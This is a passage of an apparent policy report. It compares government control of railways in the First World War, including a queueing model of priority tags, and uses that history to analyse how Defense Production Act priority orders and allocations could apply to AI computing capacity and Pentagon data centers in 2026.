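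Free carriage also hid the cost of military transport. In 1936 another MP asked how much the government had paid the railways to carry troops, nurses and munitions during the war. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, replied that it had paid no charge for carrying them and had instead guaranteed the companies' receipts (Hansard, 1936). The guarantee payments also reflected higher wages and lost civilian business, so they did not show what the army's trains had cost.

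### Two ways of sharing the cost and ending control

In both countries the armed forces decided what they needed, and railway officials worked out how to carry it. Germany had difficulty because its supreme command was increasing the demand for both troop trains and armaments without a workable limit on the total. Britain left more of the daily choices to managers who could see the state of the whole network. That may have helped, but the comparison does not prove it, because Britain's army fought overseas and the country could still import by sea, while German railways had to supply several fronts and an occupied area far larger than Belgium.

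The German army paid for its transport under the tariff in the War Services Act. Prussia and other states owned most of the railways, so much of this money went from the imperial budget to state budgets. In Britain the treasury protected private shareholders, and taxpayers carried the risk that wartime traffic would be unprofitable. Passengers in both countries faced higher fares and crowded trains, and merchants bore the cost of delayed goods.

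Military control of Germany's railways ended with the country's defeat. The army had assigned another 220 locomotives to its March 1918 offensive and stopped all leave from mid-February. From July the number of stranded wagons rose steadily until they occupied more than 300 kilometres of track, and some trains ran up to forty hours late. In October the flow reversed, and by mid-November more than 23,500 wagons of freight and wounded men had come back from the western front. The railways also had to clear the territory the army was giving up. The states still owned the worn-out network after the army's claim on it ended. In April 1920 they transferred it to the central government, creating the national railway that Bismarck had failed to obtain in 1876.

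Britain kept control of the railways for almost three years after the armistice, which gave the government and the companies time to argue over two costs that the guarantee had not settled. The companies had postponed maintenance, and the government had built track and other works for the war that might be useful in peacetime. In July 1919 the minister Auckland Geddes said that the government would pay for the overdue maintenance and the companies would pay for any war works they still needed, according to Hansard (1919).

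The Railways Act of 1921 dealt with the remaining claims. Section 11, reproduced by the Irish Statute Book, preserved the companies' right to compensation for any shortfall in net receipts up to the end of state possession. The Act also returned the railways to private owners but combined them into four regional groups, as Tarran describes. Most of the companies that had handed over control in 1914 soon ceased to exist as separate businesses.

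## Priority orders and federal control of American railroads, 1917–1920

### The act of 1862

The United States first claimed railroads on a national scale during the Civil War. On 31 January 1862, Congress passed an act that allowed Abraham Lincoln to seize railroads and telegraph lines. A court-martial could impose the death penalty on anyone who obstructed the use of a seized line in rebel territory.

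Lincoln took possession of every telegraph line in the country within a month. His order banned unapproved messages about military operations and cut off newspapers that published unapproved military news. In May the War Department took possession of all the railroads. According to the newspaper text in Civil War Notebook's *Seizure of Railroads* (2012), it told the companies to stand ready to carry troops and munitions "to the exclusion of all other business".

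Little changed for railroads in the loyal states. An 1862 army report in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports*, a collection of official papers, states that the order "technically assumed" possession. A later report in the same collection says the army had not needed to use military power over any railroad in those states. The companies had agreed to carry troops at a uniform rate, well below what private customers paid, and most kept to it as their costs rose. The lines the army ran itself were mainly in captured territory.

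The government still considered seizure an option. After ice interrupted supplies to Washington one winter, Quartermaster General Montgomery Meigs wrote in a letter printed in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports* that officials had discussed taking over the railroads to New York "more than once". *Working Magic with Cornstalks and Beanpoles* (Pfeiffer, 2011) reports that in September 1863 the war secretary, Edwin Stanton, invoked the 1862 act to send 25,000 men 1,200 miles to the Chattanooga area. Even then, two railroad companies helped the army plan the journey.

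### Voluntary coordination in 1917

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroad companies formed the Railroads' War Board to coordinate their work (EBSCO, *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*). The board got the companies to share some of their freight cars, though the government later went much further (Financial History, 2024).

By the end of 1916 the railroads were already short more than 114,000 cars, Financial History reports. Freight traffic had grown by 32 percent that year but revenue by only 17 percent, because regulators had held down rates. Skilled workers were leaving for the armaments industry, which paid better.

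Federal law also hindered the board by prohibiting pooling, the sharing of traffic or revenue between competing railroads. If one company's line was full and a rival's had room, it made sense to send the freight by the rival. But the first company would then lose the revenue, and the two could not lawfully agree to split it. The board asked the attorney general to promise not to prosecute, and he refused, according to *The Great Railroad War*, Railway Age's review of a history of the period.

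Government agencies issued priority orders by having a tag or placard put on each car they wanted moved first. No single office limited how many they issued. *Railway Age* reports that as much as 85 percent of freight in some regions had priority. Yardmasters could therefore no longer learn much from a tag about which car to move. EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* adds that government freight did not always get the priority it was promised.

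Most of the tagged freight was bound for the same eastern ports. Almost nobody coordinated the trains with the ships' departures, so cars arrived before there was a ship to load and sat on the sidings as storage. At the worst point, trains were backed up roughly 400 miles from New York City to Buffalo, and 200 ships lay at anchor waiting to load (Roads to the Great War, 2024). According to McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918), the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal at the end of the year. At about 40 feet each, those extra cars would have filled more than 1,300 miles of track.

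The congestion was self-reinforcing because ships needed coal to sail, and some of that coal was stuck on trains hundreds of miles inland. Until the ships sailed, the piers could not take more cargo, and the railcars waiting behind them could not unload.

In 1862 the army had known how to prevent this. Herman Haupt, who ran its railroads in Virginia, made it a rule to send supplies forward only when they were needed and to have cars unloaded and returned promptly. He also had written authority to keep generals from interfering. When one general stopped four trains outside Alexandria to demand transport for his own men, Haupt produced a dispatch from the army's chief of staff and got the trains back. In 1917 no railroad official could overrule an agency in this way.

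### Why too many priorities defeat the purpose

A standard model from queueing theory shows what happens as more freight gets priority. In the model, cars arrive at random at a pier with one crane, which unloads one car at a time. A tagged car goes ahead of every untagged car in line, but the crane finishes any car it has started.

Let *b* be the share of time the crane is busy, and *a* the share of time it spends on tagged cars. *R* is the average time a newly arrived car waits for the crane to finish the car already under it, counting zero if the crane is idle.

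A tagged car waits for *R* and then for the tagged cars already in line. If its average wait is *W*, unloading those cars takes *aW* on average. So *W* = *R* + *aW*, which gives

*W* = *R* / (1 − *a*).

An untagged car has to wait for the same things, for the untagged cars ahead of it, and for every tagged car that arrives while it is standing there. If its average wait is *V*, the last two items together take *bV*. So *V* = *R* + *aW* + *bV*, which gives

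*V* = *R* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Now suppose that the crane is busy 95 percent of the time and that tagged and untagged cars take equally long to unload.

| Share of cars tagged | Wait for a tagged car | Wait for an untagged car | Average over all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20*R* | 20*R* |
| 20 percent | 1.2*R* | 25*R* | 20*R* |
| 85 percent | 5.2*R* | 104*R* | 20*R* |
| All | 20*R* | – | 20*R* |

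If *R* is one hour, tagging a fifth of the cars cuts their wait from 20 hours to little more than one and adds five hours to the wait for the other cars. That may be justified if the tagged cars hold ammunition. With 85 percent tagged, a tagged car waits more than five hours and an untagged one more than four days. The average wait stays at 20 hours however many cars are tagged, because tags change the order of the line but don't make the crane work faster.

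The formulas also show why agencies kept issuing tags. When the crane is busy 95 percent of the time, an untagged car waits twenty times as long as a tagged one, however many cars have tags. An officer who leaves the tag off his freight therefore delays it greatly and barely shortens the wait for others. Every agency has a reason to tag everything, even though all of them would get their urgent freight sooner if they tagged less. Only someone with authority over all the agencies can limit the number of tags.

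The model understates the delays at 85 percent in one respect, because it assumes that the crane works at the same speed however long the line grows. On a real railroad, waiting cars eventually block the way to the pier, as they had blocked Prussian stations in 1866. By the model's figures alone, tagged freight should have moved tolerably well in 1917, since a wait of 5.2*R* is still much shorter than the 20*R* of a line without tags.

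Priority also creates extra work, because crews have to move other cars out of the way to get a tagged car out of the middle of a train. If this work raises the load from 95 to 98 percent, with 85 percent of cars still tagged, the wait for an untagged car rises from 104*R* to about 300*R*. At 100 percent load, the queue of untagged cars grows without limit.

The model also does not account for what the cars contain. It treats a tagged gun and an untagged load of coal as separate items, but the ship meant to carry the gun could not leave without the coal. Real ports had many piers, and freight often arrived in bunches after a storm. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate how priorities work and are not estimates of delays in 1917.

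### The takeover of December 1917

By the end of 1917, according to Railway Age, the War Board and many railroad managers were themselves asking the government to run the railroads as one system. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson announced that it would. He argued in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that private management had been given its chance, but "no zeal or ability could overcome insuperable obstacles".

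President Wilson took control of the railroads under the Army Appropriation Act of August 1916, in which Congress had authorized the president in wartime to take possession of any transportation system and use it for troops, war material and other emergency purposes, excluding other traffic as far as necessary. The government only rented the railroads, as Burns points out in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, although many accounts call the takeover a nationalization.

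Wilson made his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, director general of a new agency, the United States Railroad Administration. The national network had 397,014 miles of track, counting sidings and second tracks, and 1.7 million employees. It belonged to 2,905 companies, but only 185 of them ran major systems. About half of the companies ran small lines that each served a single factory or industry, and McAdoo soon returned some of these because the government had no use for them.

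The transport jam was slow to clear because the winter was exceptionally cold and many locomotives were out of order. On 17 January 1918, three weeks after the takeover, the federal Fuel Administration announced that factories in the eastern states would close for four days to help clear the jam and let waiting ships get their coal.

### What the owners received

Three months later, on 21 March, the U.S. Congress (1918) passed the Federal Control Act, which set the terms of payment. Each railroad could receive up to its average yearly operating income for the three years that ended on 30 June 1917. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, calculated the average. If those years had been so abnormal that the result was plainly unfair, the president could agree on a different sum.

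Suppose a company's operating income was $8 million, $10 million and $15 million in the three years. The government agrees to pay it the average, $11 million, for each year of federal control. If federal managers earn $7 million from the line in 1918, the government covers the $4 million shortfall. If they earn $13 million, the government keeps the extra $2 million.

Britain had guaranteed its companies the net receipts of 1913, the last full year of peace. The American formula was more favorable to the owners because it included the boom of 1916, when the railroads' operating income rose by 23 percent. In return, they gave up any further gain, needed the president's approval to pay dividends above their usual rate, and had to pay the special war taxes themselves.

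The fixed payment removed the obstacle that had defeated the War Board. A company now received the same income whether its own line or a rival's carried the freight, so McAdoo could send a train by whichever route had room.

A company that rejected the government's offer could take its claim to a board of three referees, and then to the Court of Claims. While the claim was pending, the government could pay the company up to 90 percent of the estimated amount. This procedure protected owners better than the act of 1862, which had left the final decision on compensation to Congress.

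The act also covered construction, which the German constitution had left unclear. The president could order a railroad to build an extension or a terminal, or to buy locomotives, for the war or in the public interest, and could lend it the money at interest. A company that thought the work had caused it a loss could claim compensation through the same referees. Federal managers had to return each railroad in about the condition in which they had received it. This was bound to cause disputes, since nobody had surveyed the whole network before the takeover, which happened during heavy snow and freight congestion.

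To pay for all this Congress provided a revolving fund of $500 million, which the railroads' earnings were supposed to replenish.

### One network

McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. Unlike the British general managers, these executives had to resign from their companies first, because McAdoo thought a manager could not serve both the shareholders and the government. Below the top level, though, most of the people who had run a line before the takeover kept running it.

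The new managers ignored the routes that shippers asked for if another was faster. They pooled freight cars and stopped charging railroads rent for using each other's cars. In Chicago, where 40 railroads had their own yards and stations, they decided which line should use which terminal. In Pennsylvania, they sent Baltimore and Ohio trains over the tracks of two competitors. They also moved fast through freight between Chicago and the east coast to more northern lines, which left the tracks around Pittsburgh free for coal and steel shipped from there.

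Some of these decisions hurt particular companies. The Pennsylvania Railroad lost western traffic to the New York Central, its great rival, and its officers resented taking orders from a regional director who had come from that company. The compensation formula protected the Pennsylvania's income for the time being, but it would not make up for any customers who got used to the New York Central and stayed with it.

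The Railroad Administration also ordered more than 100,000 freight cars and 1,930 locomotives for $380 million, according to *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. These purchases addressed a shortage that priority tags could not fix, but new cars took months to build and were no help in the first winter.

McAdoo claimed large savings from the end of competition. Closing ticket and freight offices and cutting advertising would save an estimated $23.6 million. He put the savings on senior salaries at $4.6 million and on lawyers at about $1.5 million. The text of his report gives a reduction of 400 senior officers, but its table shows only 264. The difference is 136 people in the new regional and central offices, whom the text leaves out.

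McAdoo raised wages by up to 43 percent for the lowest-paid employees, with smaller increases for those who earned more and nothing for those on $250 a month. He also introduced a basic eight-hour day and ordered equal pay for women and for black employees who did the same work as white men. A separate award gave some 500,000 mechanics and other shop workers about 13 cents an hour more. At eight hours a day and 300 days a year, this raise came to about $156 million a year, five times the combined savings on offices, salaries and lawyers.

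To cover the higher costs, McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent and set a minimum passenger fare of three cents a mile. Under the Federal Control Act, he could bring new rates into force immediately. The Interstate Commerce Commission could review them afterwards if someone complained, but could no longer suspend them in the meantime. The private companies had wanted such increases for years. McAdoo assumed the extra revenue would roughly match the extra costs, but admitted that this was "more or less conjectural".

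Passenger travel did not fall. In August 1918 McAdoo acknowledged complaints about overcrowded trains and asked the public to avoid unnecessary trips. Better-paid workers were moving between jobs, and families were visiting soldiers in training camps.

In July 1918 Congress let Wilson take over the telegraph and telephone systems too, and the Post Office controlled them from 1 August. The immediate reason was a threatened strike at Western Union, the largest telegraph company, rather than a backlog of messages. The companies' own staff kept the lines working, and the government compensated the owners. Postmaster General Albert Burleson raised telephone charges, which made federal control unpopular, and the companies had their systems back by August 1919. Lincoln had taken the telegraph chiefly to control military news, but Burleson mostly dealt with labor trouble and rising costs.

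### The return of the railroads and the dispute over federal control

The Federal Control Act allowed the government to keep the railroads for up to 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, so this period had not begun when the railroads were returned. The act was expressly emergency legislation and left future ownership unsettled. Federal control ended by a political decision, which Congress enacted in the *Transportation Act of 1920*. The companies regained their lines at 12:01 a.m. on 1 March 1920, almost sixteen months after the armistice. Walker Hines, a railroad executive who had replaced McAdoo in January 1919, was then director general.

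The $500 million fund proved too small, and Congress had to vote more money in June 1919. Federal control cost taxpayers $1.6 billion, according to an advertisement that the car builder Pullman-Standard published after the Second World War. That is more than three times the original fund, or about $60 million a month. Pullman-Standard sold freight cars to private railroads and had an interest in making government operation look expensive, so its figure may be too high.

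Pullman-Standard contrasted this loss with the $4.6 billion that privately run railroads paid in federal taxes during the Second World War. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since part of the earlier deficit was income that the government had promised to the owners. Another part arose because freight rates lagged behind wages and prices, which benefited shippers at taxpayers' expense. Private companies would also have had to raise wages in 1918 or keep losing workers to munitions factories.

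McAdoo's best evidence for federal control was that the backlog had cleared. By September 1918 the 180,000 surplus cars were gone, and the eastern lines held no more loaded cars than normal. He was reporting on his own work. The spring must also have helped, since he listed the severe winter among the causes of the jam. But warm weather alone does not explain why the jam did not return while the army was sending far more men and supplies to France than in 1917. Common use of cars, terminals and routes directly addressed the problems that the War Board had been unable to solve.

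It is harder to say whether the government had to take over the railroads to get these results. Wilson treated the failure of voluntary coordination as proof that it did. Yet the companies had never been free to try what McAdoo did, because the law against pooling stayed in force until the government took over. If Congress had suspended that law in the summer of 1917 and let the companies raise their rates, they might have shared their cars and lines without a takeover.

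They still could not have stopped the government's own agencies from tagging 85 percent of the freight as priority. The president could have done that without taking over a single railroad, by giving one office the sole right to issue priorities and telling it to issue few. Federal control did give one official power over the whole network, and it probably cleared the ports faster than the War Board would have. But the government had caused part of the disorder that federal control fixed.

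## Priority orders for computing capacity under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the main legal basis for priority orders in the United States. Congress passed it in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and has renewed it many times. Agencies mostly use it to buy weapons and their components, but nothing in it excludes computing capacity.

### The powers that remain

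The original Defense Production Act had seven titles, and Congress has let four of them lapse. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the remaining three in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

| Title | Main powers | Possible use for compute |
|---|---|---|
| I | Putting defense contracts first; allocating supplies | Moving the Pentagon ahead of a cloud provider's other customers |
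| III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Helping to pay for a data center, a chip factory or a power line |
| VII | Definitions, information-gathering, voluntary agreements between companies | Letting cloud providers plan together for an emergency |

Title VII defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure protection, so a priority order does not have to be for the armed forces.

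Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act address the antitrust problem that hampered the Railroads' War Board in 1917. Companies that follow a government-approved agreement have a defense against antitrust charges. In June 2026, President Donald Trump authorized the defense secretary to use such agreements for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*. Cloud providers could use a similar agreement to decide in advance whose machines would take over if a large data center failed.

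In an October 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden used Title VII to make companies report their largest AI training runs and computing clusters, but he did not claim any of their computing capacity. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Until 1953 the act also let the president requisition property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. His government considered the act's requisition procedure too slow, so he claimed that his powers as president were enough. That June, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private businesses, and that Truman had none.

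The ruling does not forbid every takeover. When Wilson took control of the railroads in 1917, a statute allowed it, and a version of that wartime power over transportation systems is still in force. But a data center is not a transportation system, and the Defense Production Act no longer authorizes seizure. A president who wanted to take over a data center would need authority from another law.

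### How a rated order works

A rated order usually begins as an ordinary purchase. A contracting officer at the Defense Department adds a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. The president does not have to approve the order. From fiscal year 2018 to 2024, agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders, or nearly a thousand a day, according to government auditors cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone.

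A Commerce Department regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, sets two priority ratings, DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. Only the defense secretary or deputy secretary can decide that a program deserves DX, which keeps the rating scarce, whereas nobody had that power over the railway priority tags of 1917.

The delivery date also limits how much other work a rating disrupts, because the supplier has to rearrange that work only if it cannot otherwise meet the date. The date must be specific, so "as soon as possible" does not count.

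A company has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. For some emergency orders, the deadline can be only hours.

The company must reject an order that it cannot fill by the required date, and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject an order that would interfere with orders it has already accepted at the same or a higher rating. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item or service. It may not refuse because the order conflicts with unrated orders.

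A company can also normally refuse a rated order for something it produces only for its own use, if it has not sold any in the past two years. A technology company that uses all its accelerators for its own models could therefore have a good case for refusing to rent them to the Pentagon. Once it rents some out, it has to accept rated orders up to roughly that amount. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it probably has to accept rated orders for that part of its capacity. The Commerce Department can override the exception for own use.

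The government pays for what it orders. The act does not authorize price controls, and the regulation forbids suppliers from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The price of a rated order therefore follows the market, unlike the German army's tariff for trains.

Section 707 of the act protects anyone who complies with an order from liability for the results, so if a rated order makes a company late for its other customers, those customers can't recover damages for the delay. The Supreme Court held in 1996, in a case brought by makers of Agent Orange, that the section does not oblige the government to repay the company's own losses. A company that willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a small sum for a large cloud provider. But the responsible managers could go to prison for up to a year, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

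A supplier that needs parts or services to fill a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. This partly solves the problem that different companies control the chips and the models. If the Pentagon places a rated order with an AI developer for its model, the developer has to place a rated order with its cloud provider for the machines. The cloud provider can do the same with an American chip company, but the rating has no legal force over a factory in Taiwan.

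### Allocation

A rated order affects the supplier that receives it and the companies further up its supply chain. Allocation is a broader power to divide materials, services or facilities among users. On the imaginary railway, a government office with this power could decide how many of the eighteen daily trains carry troops, coal or anything else, as well as who gets the six o'clock slot.

The Commerce Department's regulation provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, and could make a cloud provider keep 20,000 accelerators free. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use, and could limit the share of accelerators the provider rents out for training commercial models. A directive requires a company to take or avoid a specific action.

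The government uses allocation much less often than priority orders. The regulation treats allocation as a fallback when priority orders are not enough. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### An order for 20,000 accelerators

No rated order for AI compute is publicly known. The government does not normally announce individual ratings, so some of the 2.5 million rated orders may have covered servers or cloud services. The Pentagon has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but that dispute was about the company's models rather than computing capacity.

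Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 accelerators and has committed 90,000 of them. It receives a DO order for 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, starting in a month. It already rents accelerators to government and private customers on similar terms, so it has no ground to refuse the order and accepts it. The 10,000 uncommitted accelerators cover half the order, and the provider has to take the other 10,000 from capacity it has committed to others.

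| Use of the accelerators | Before the order | If the provider displaces an AI developer | If the provider gives up its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rated order | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Earlier DO order | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI developer | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Other customers | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Provider's own research | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Uncommitted | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

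The new order cannot displace the earlier DO order because both have the same rating. The regulation does not rank unrated customers, so the provider chooses which of them to displace. It might choose the customer with the cheapest contract or the one least likely to move to a competitor. If the provider also trains its own models, it has a reason to take machines from a competing developer rather than from its own research. The act has no equivalent of McAdoo's rule that railroad executives resign from their companies before running the lines for the government.

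At $2 per accelerator-hour, the government pays $86.4 million for the 90 days. If the provider displaces the developer, it loses $43.2 million in rent on those 10,000 accelerators, but the government's payment replaces that income. The provider also earns $43.2 million from the 10,000 that were uncommitted, so it gains from the order, before accounting for electricity and any damage to its relationship with the developer.

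The developer bears the loss. If it was using all 50,000 accelerators for a 90-day training run, it completes 80 percent of the work in that time and needs another 18 days once it gets its machines back. If 10,000 accelerators were available elsewhere at $3 an hour, renting them would avoid the delay but cost $21.6 million more than the original contract. The developer can't recover its losses from the provider, and the act gives it no claim against the government. Merchants whose freight waited behind tagged cars in 1917 were in much the same position.

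The estimate of 10,000 displaced accelerators is probably low, because providers keep some free to replace ones that fail. If the provider needs 3,000 spares, the order displaces 13,000. More notice could reduce the number. With a delivery date nine months away, the provider might buy 10,000 new accelerators and put a DO rating on its order to the chip company. Its own customers would keep their accelerators, but some of the chip company's other buyers would wait longer.

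If the government then placed a second DO-rated order, for 80,000 accelerators, the provider would have only 75,000 in unrated use to divert. It would have to reject the order for that date and offer a later date. A DX rating would let the government displace the earlier DO orders too, but the provider could still supply only the machines it has.

### What is unsettled for cloud services

The priority system developed around factories, which can finish a rated batch of radios, deliver it and return to civilian work. A cloud provider delivers its service continuously, and the customers a rated order displaces may have programs running. Rated orders come before accepted unrated ones, which suggests that the provider can interrupt those customers, but no court appears to have ruled on this for cloud services. The act also sets no general limit on the length of a rated contract, and a three-year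 order for a fifth of a provider's machines would be hard to distinguish from an allocation.

The distinction between materials and services matters because the president must make certain findings before controlling the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and it must be impossible to meet defense needs for it in another way without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. An accelerator is plainly a material, but an hour of its use looks more like a service. If courts agreed, the government could control much of the rental market without making these findings. A cloud customer could reply that the act's definition of materials includes some services connected with using them.

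It is also unclear what counts as a comparable price, since a large customer with a three-year contract may pay far less than the advertised rate. The government would want the large customer's discount for a 90-day order, and the provider would argue that only other short contracts are comparable.

Section 707 protects the provider from damages and penalties, but cloud contracts often promise automatic credits when a service is interrupted. A court might treat these credits as a penalty or as a lower price for less service. A foreign court applying foreign contract law might not recognize the protection. The contract may settle some of these questions if it excuses delays caused by government priorities. In 1976 a federal appeals court allowed an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War to rely on such a clause, even though the government had made some of its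 priority requests informally.

The displaced customer's best remaining argument might be that the government has taken its contract and owes compensation under the Constitution, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1923. The government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918, and Omnia Commercial Company lost a valuable contract to buy steel plate. The Court held that the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A cloud customer could argue that a long lease of particular machines is closer to property than a promise of future steel, but most customers rent an amount of capacity rather than specific machines.

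### Money for the power grid

Data centers also need electricity, and the government has used the act to finance its supply. In April 2026, President Trump issued several determinations under Title III on energy, including the electrical grid, large-scale energy infrastructure and natural gas. A determination is a formal finding that the country needs more of something for its defense and that the market will not supply enough in time. It allows the government to spend money to relieve the shortage, but it does not give any customer priority.

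The grid determination covers transformers, transmission lines and conductors. The Energy Department cited it when offering up to $50 million for a two-year project to add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity for Appalachian Power's customers in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That is nearly enough for three 100-megawatt data centers, though the utility also serves homes and factories. Title III money can pay for an additional transformer, which takes longer than a rated order but doesn't make another buyer wait for theirs.

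The money came from $1 billion that Congress had set aside in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the act since fiscal year 2020, and that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. Most of the examples it gives from that request are for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions rather than computing capacity.

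### Critics and defenders of broad use

Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." In his view, presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. Biden used the act for clean energy, and Trump has used it for coal and gas.

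The energy projects give this criticism some support. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the administration announced aid for a gas pipeline alongside a Republican congressman in a close race, and for the Appalachian Power project alongside another whose seat looked vulnerable. Roll Call also reports up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California, where an electoral motive is harder to see. Such a broad definition of defense makes it easy to justify projects chosen for political reasons, though the timing of the announcements does not prove that officials chose these projects that way.

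Defenders reply that a country must start making more shells or transformers before a war begins, because new factories take years to build. Congress has included energy and critical infrastructure in the act's definition of national defense. During the pandemic, some members of Congress complained that the first Trump administration was too slow to use its powers under the act. Defenders can also point to the munitions shortages that the war with Iran has made more worrying, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied in June that there was a crisis.

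The defenders' argument is strong for goods that are scarce and slow to make, but weaker as a reason to let presidents choose projects freely. Most of the critics' examples concern subsidies, which appear in the budget and require money from Congress. A rated order for compute would instead shift much of its cost to displaced customers, and that cost would not appear in any appropriation. A broad definition of defense therefore deserves more scrutiny in Title I than in Title III.

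### The December deadline and the House bill

Most of the act's powers are temporary, and they lapsed on 30 September 2025 when Congress failed to renew them. Suppliers still had to fill rated orders they had already accepted, and Section 707 stayed in force, but agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already had a rating.

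Congress later revived the powers until 30 September 2026. It then extended them to 11 December in a temporary funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Federal funding was also due to run out on 11 December, and that deadline still stood on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House had suggested another temporary funding law, to last until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Such a law would extend the Defense Production Act only if Congress included an extension, as it did in September.

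If the act lapses again, a cloud provider that accepted a rated order for 20,000 accelerators on 10 December, before the lapse, will still have to fill it. If the same request first arrives on 12 December, after the lapse, the provider can treat it as an ordinary offer and decline.

A longer renewal, to September 2031, is pending in the U.S. House of Representatives. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill, H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 41–0 in April. The act currently lets the president prioritize contracts that are "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The bill would delete "or appropriate" and raise the maximum fine for violations to $100,000.

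The bill would also require a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency before the president could use certain Title I powers. It puts this condition in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. Read literally, the condition would restrict that kind of control but not ordinary rated orders. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it would limit priority orders in general. On that reading, each of the nearly one thousand rated orders a day would have to address a declared emergency. That might not be hard, because presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once.

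Under the bill, the government could control a material's general distribution for one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. The bill would also let agencies waive or revise their priority rules to buy "critical technologies" faster. If that term covers accelerators, an agency could shorten the fifteen days a cloud provider now has to answer a DO order, or remove the exception for machines a company keeps for its own use.

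## Reserved and government-owned computing capacity for the military

A rated order gets the Pentagon compute by putting it ahead of a provider's other customers. The Pentagon can avoid much of the disruption to them by arranging capacity in advance. It can build its own data centers, lease Army land to private operators in return for a share of their capacity, or pay cloud providers to make machines available in an emergency. How much capacity is worth paying for in peacetime depends on how much computing a war would require.

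### Demand in the 2026 war with Iran

During the war with Iran, US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. They struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Network use quadrupled, and "agentic workflows", in which AI models carry out a series of steps on their own, processed 894 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a day. Stanley said his biggest fear was that the Pentagon would not keep up with the troops' demand for the technology.

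The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank that wants the Pentagon to set up a compute reserve, gives a much higher figure of 20 billion tokens a day at the peak. It reports a rise of 4,425 percent, which implies a starting level of about 440 million a day. The two figures are compatible if Stanley described agentic work on a typical day and the think tank counted every use on the busiest day.

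Twenty billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second. If one accelerator could handle 500 tokens a second, 463 could do the work at a steady rate. Allowing ten times as many for busy hours, larger models and breakdowns gives fewer than 5,000. The assumed speed could be far off, and training a model takes many more chips than running it. Even so, these figures do not suggest that the war came close to using up American compute. The military was more likely short of accelerators on which it may run classified work, and Stanley spoke of removing obstacles to running advanced models "in classified environments".

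A larger war could require much more computing capacity. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, who warned that a shortfall could be "catastrophic". The Special Competitive Studies Project expects a war with China to need far more compute than the Pentagon now plans for. The war with Iran is weak evidence about how much a war with China would need, because China could do much more to disrupt American networks and would force commanders to follow many more targets.

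### Data centers owned by the Pentagon

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for a program it calls the AI Arsenal. The money would pay for hardened data centers at several sites, accredited to handle highly sensitive intelligence, and for their first accelerators and supercomputers. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

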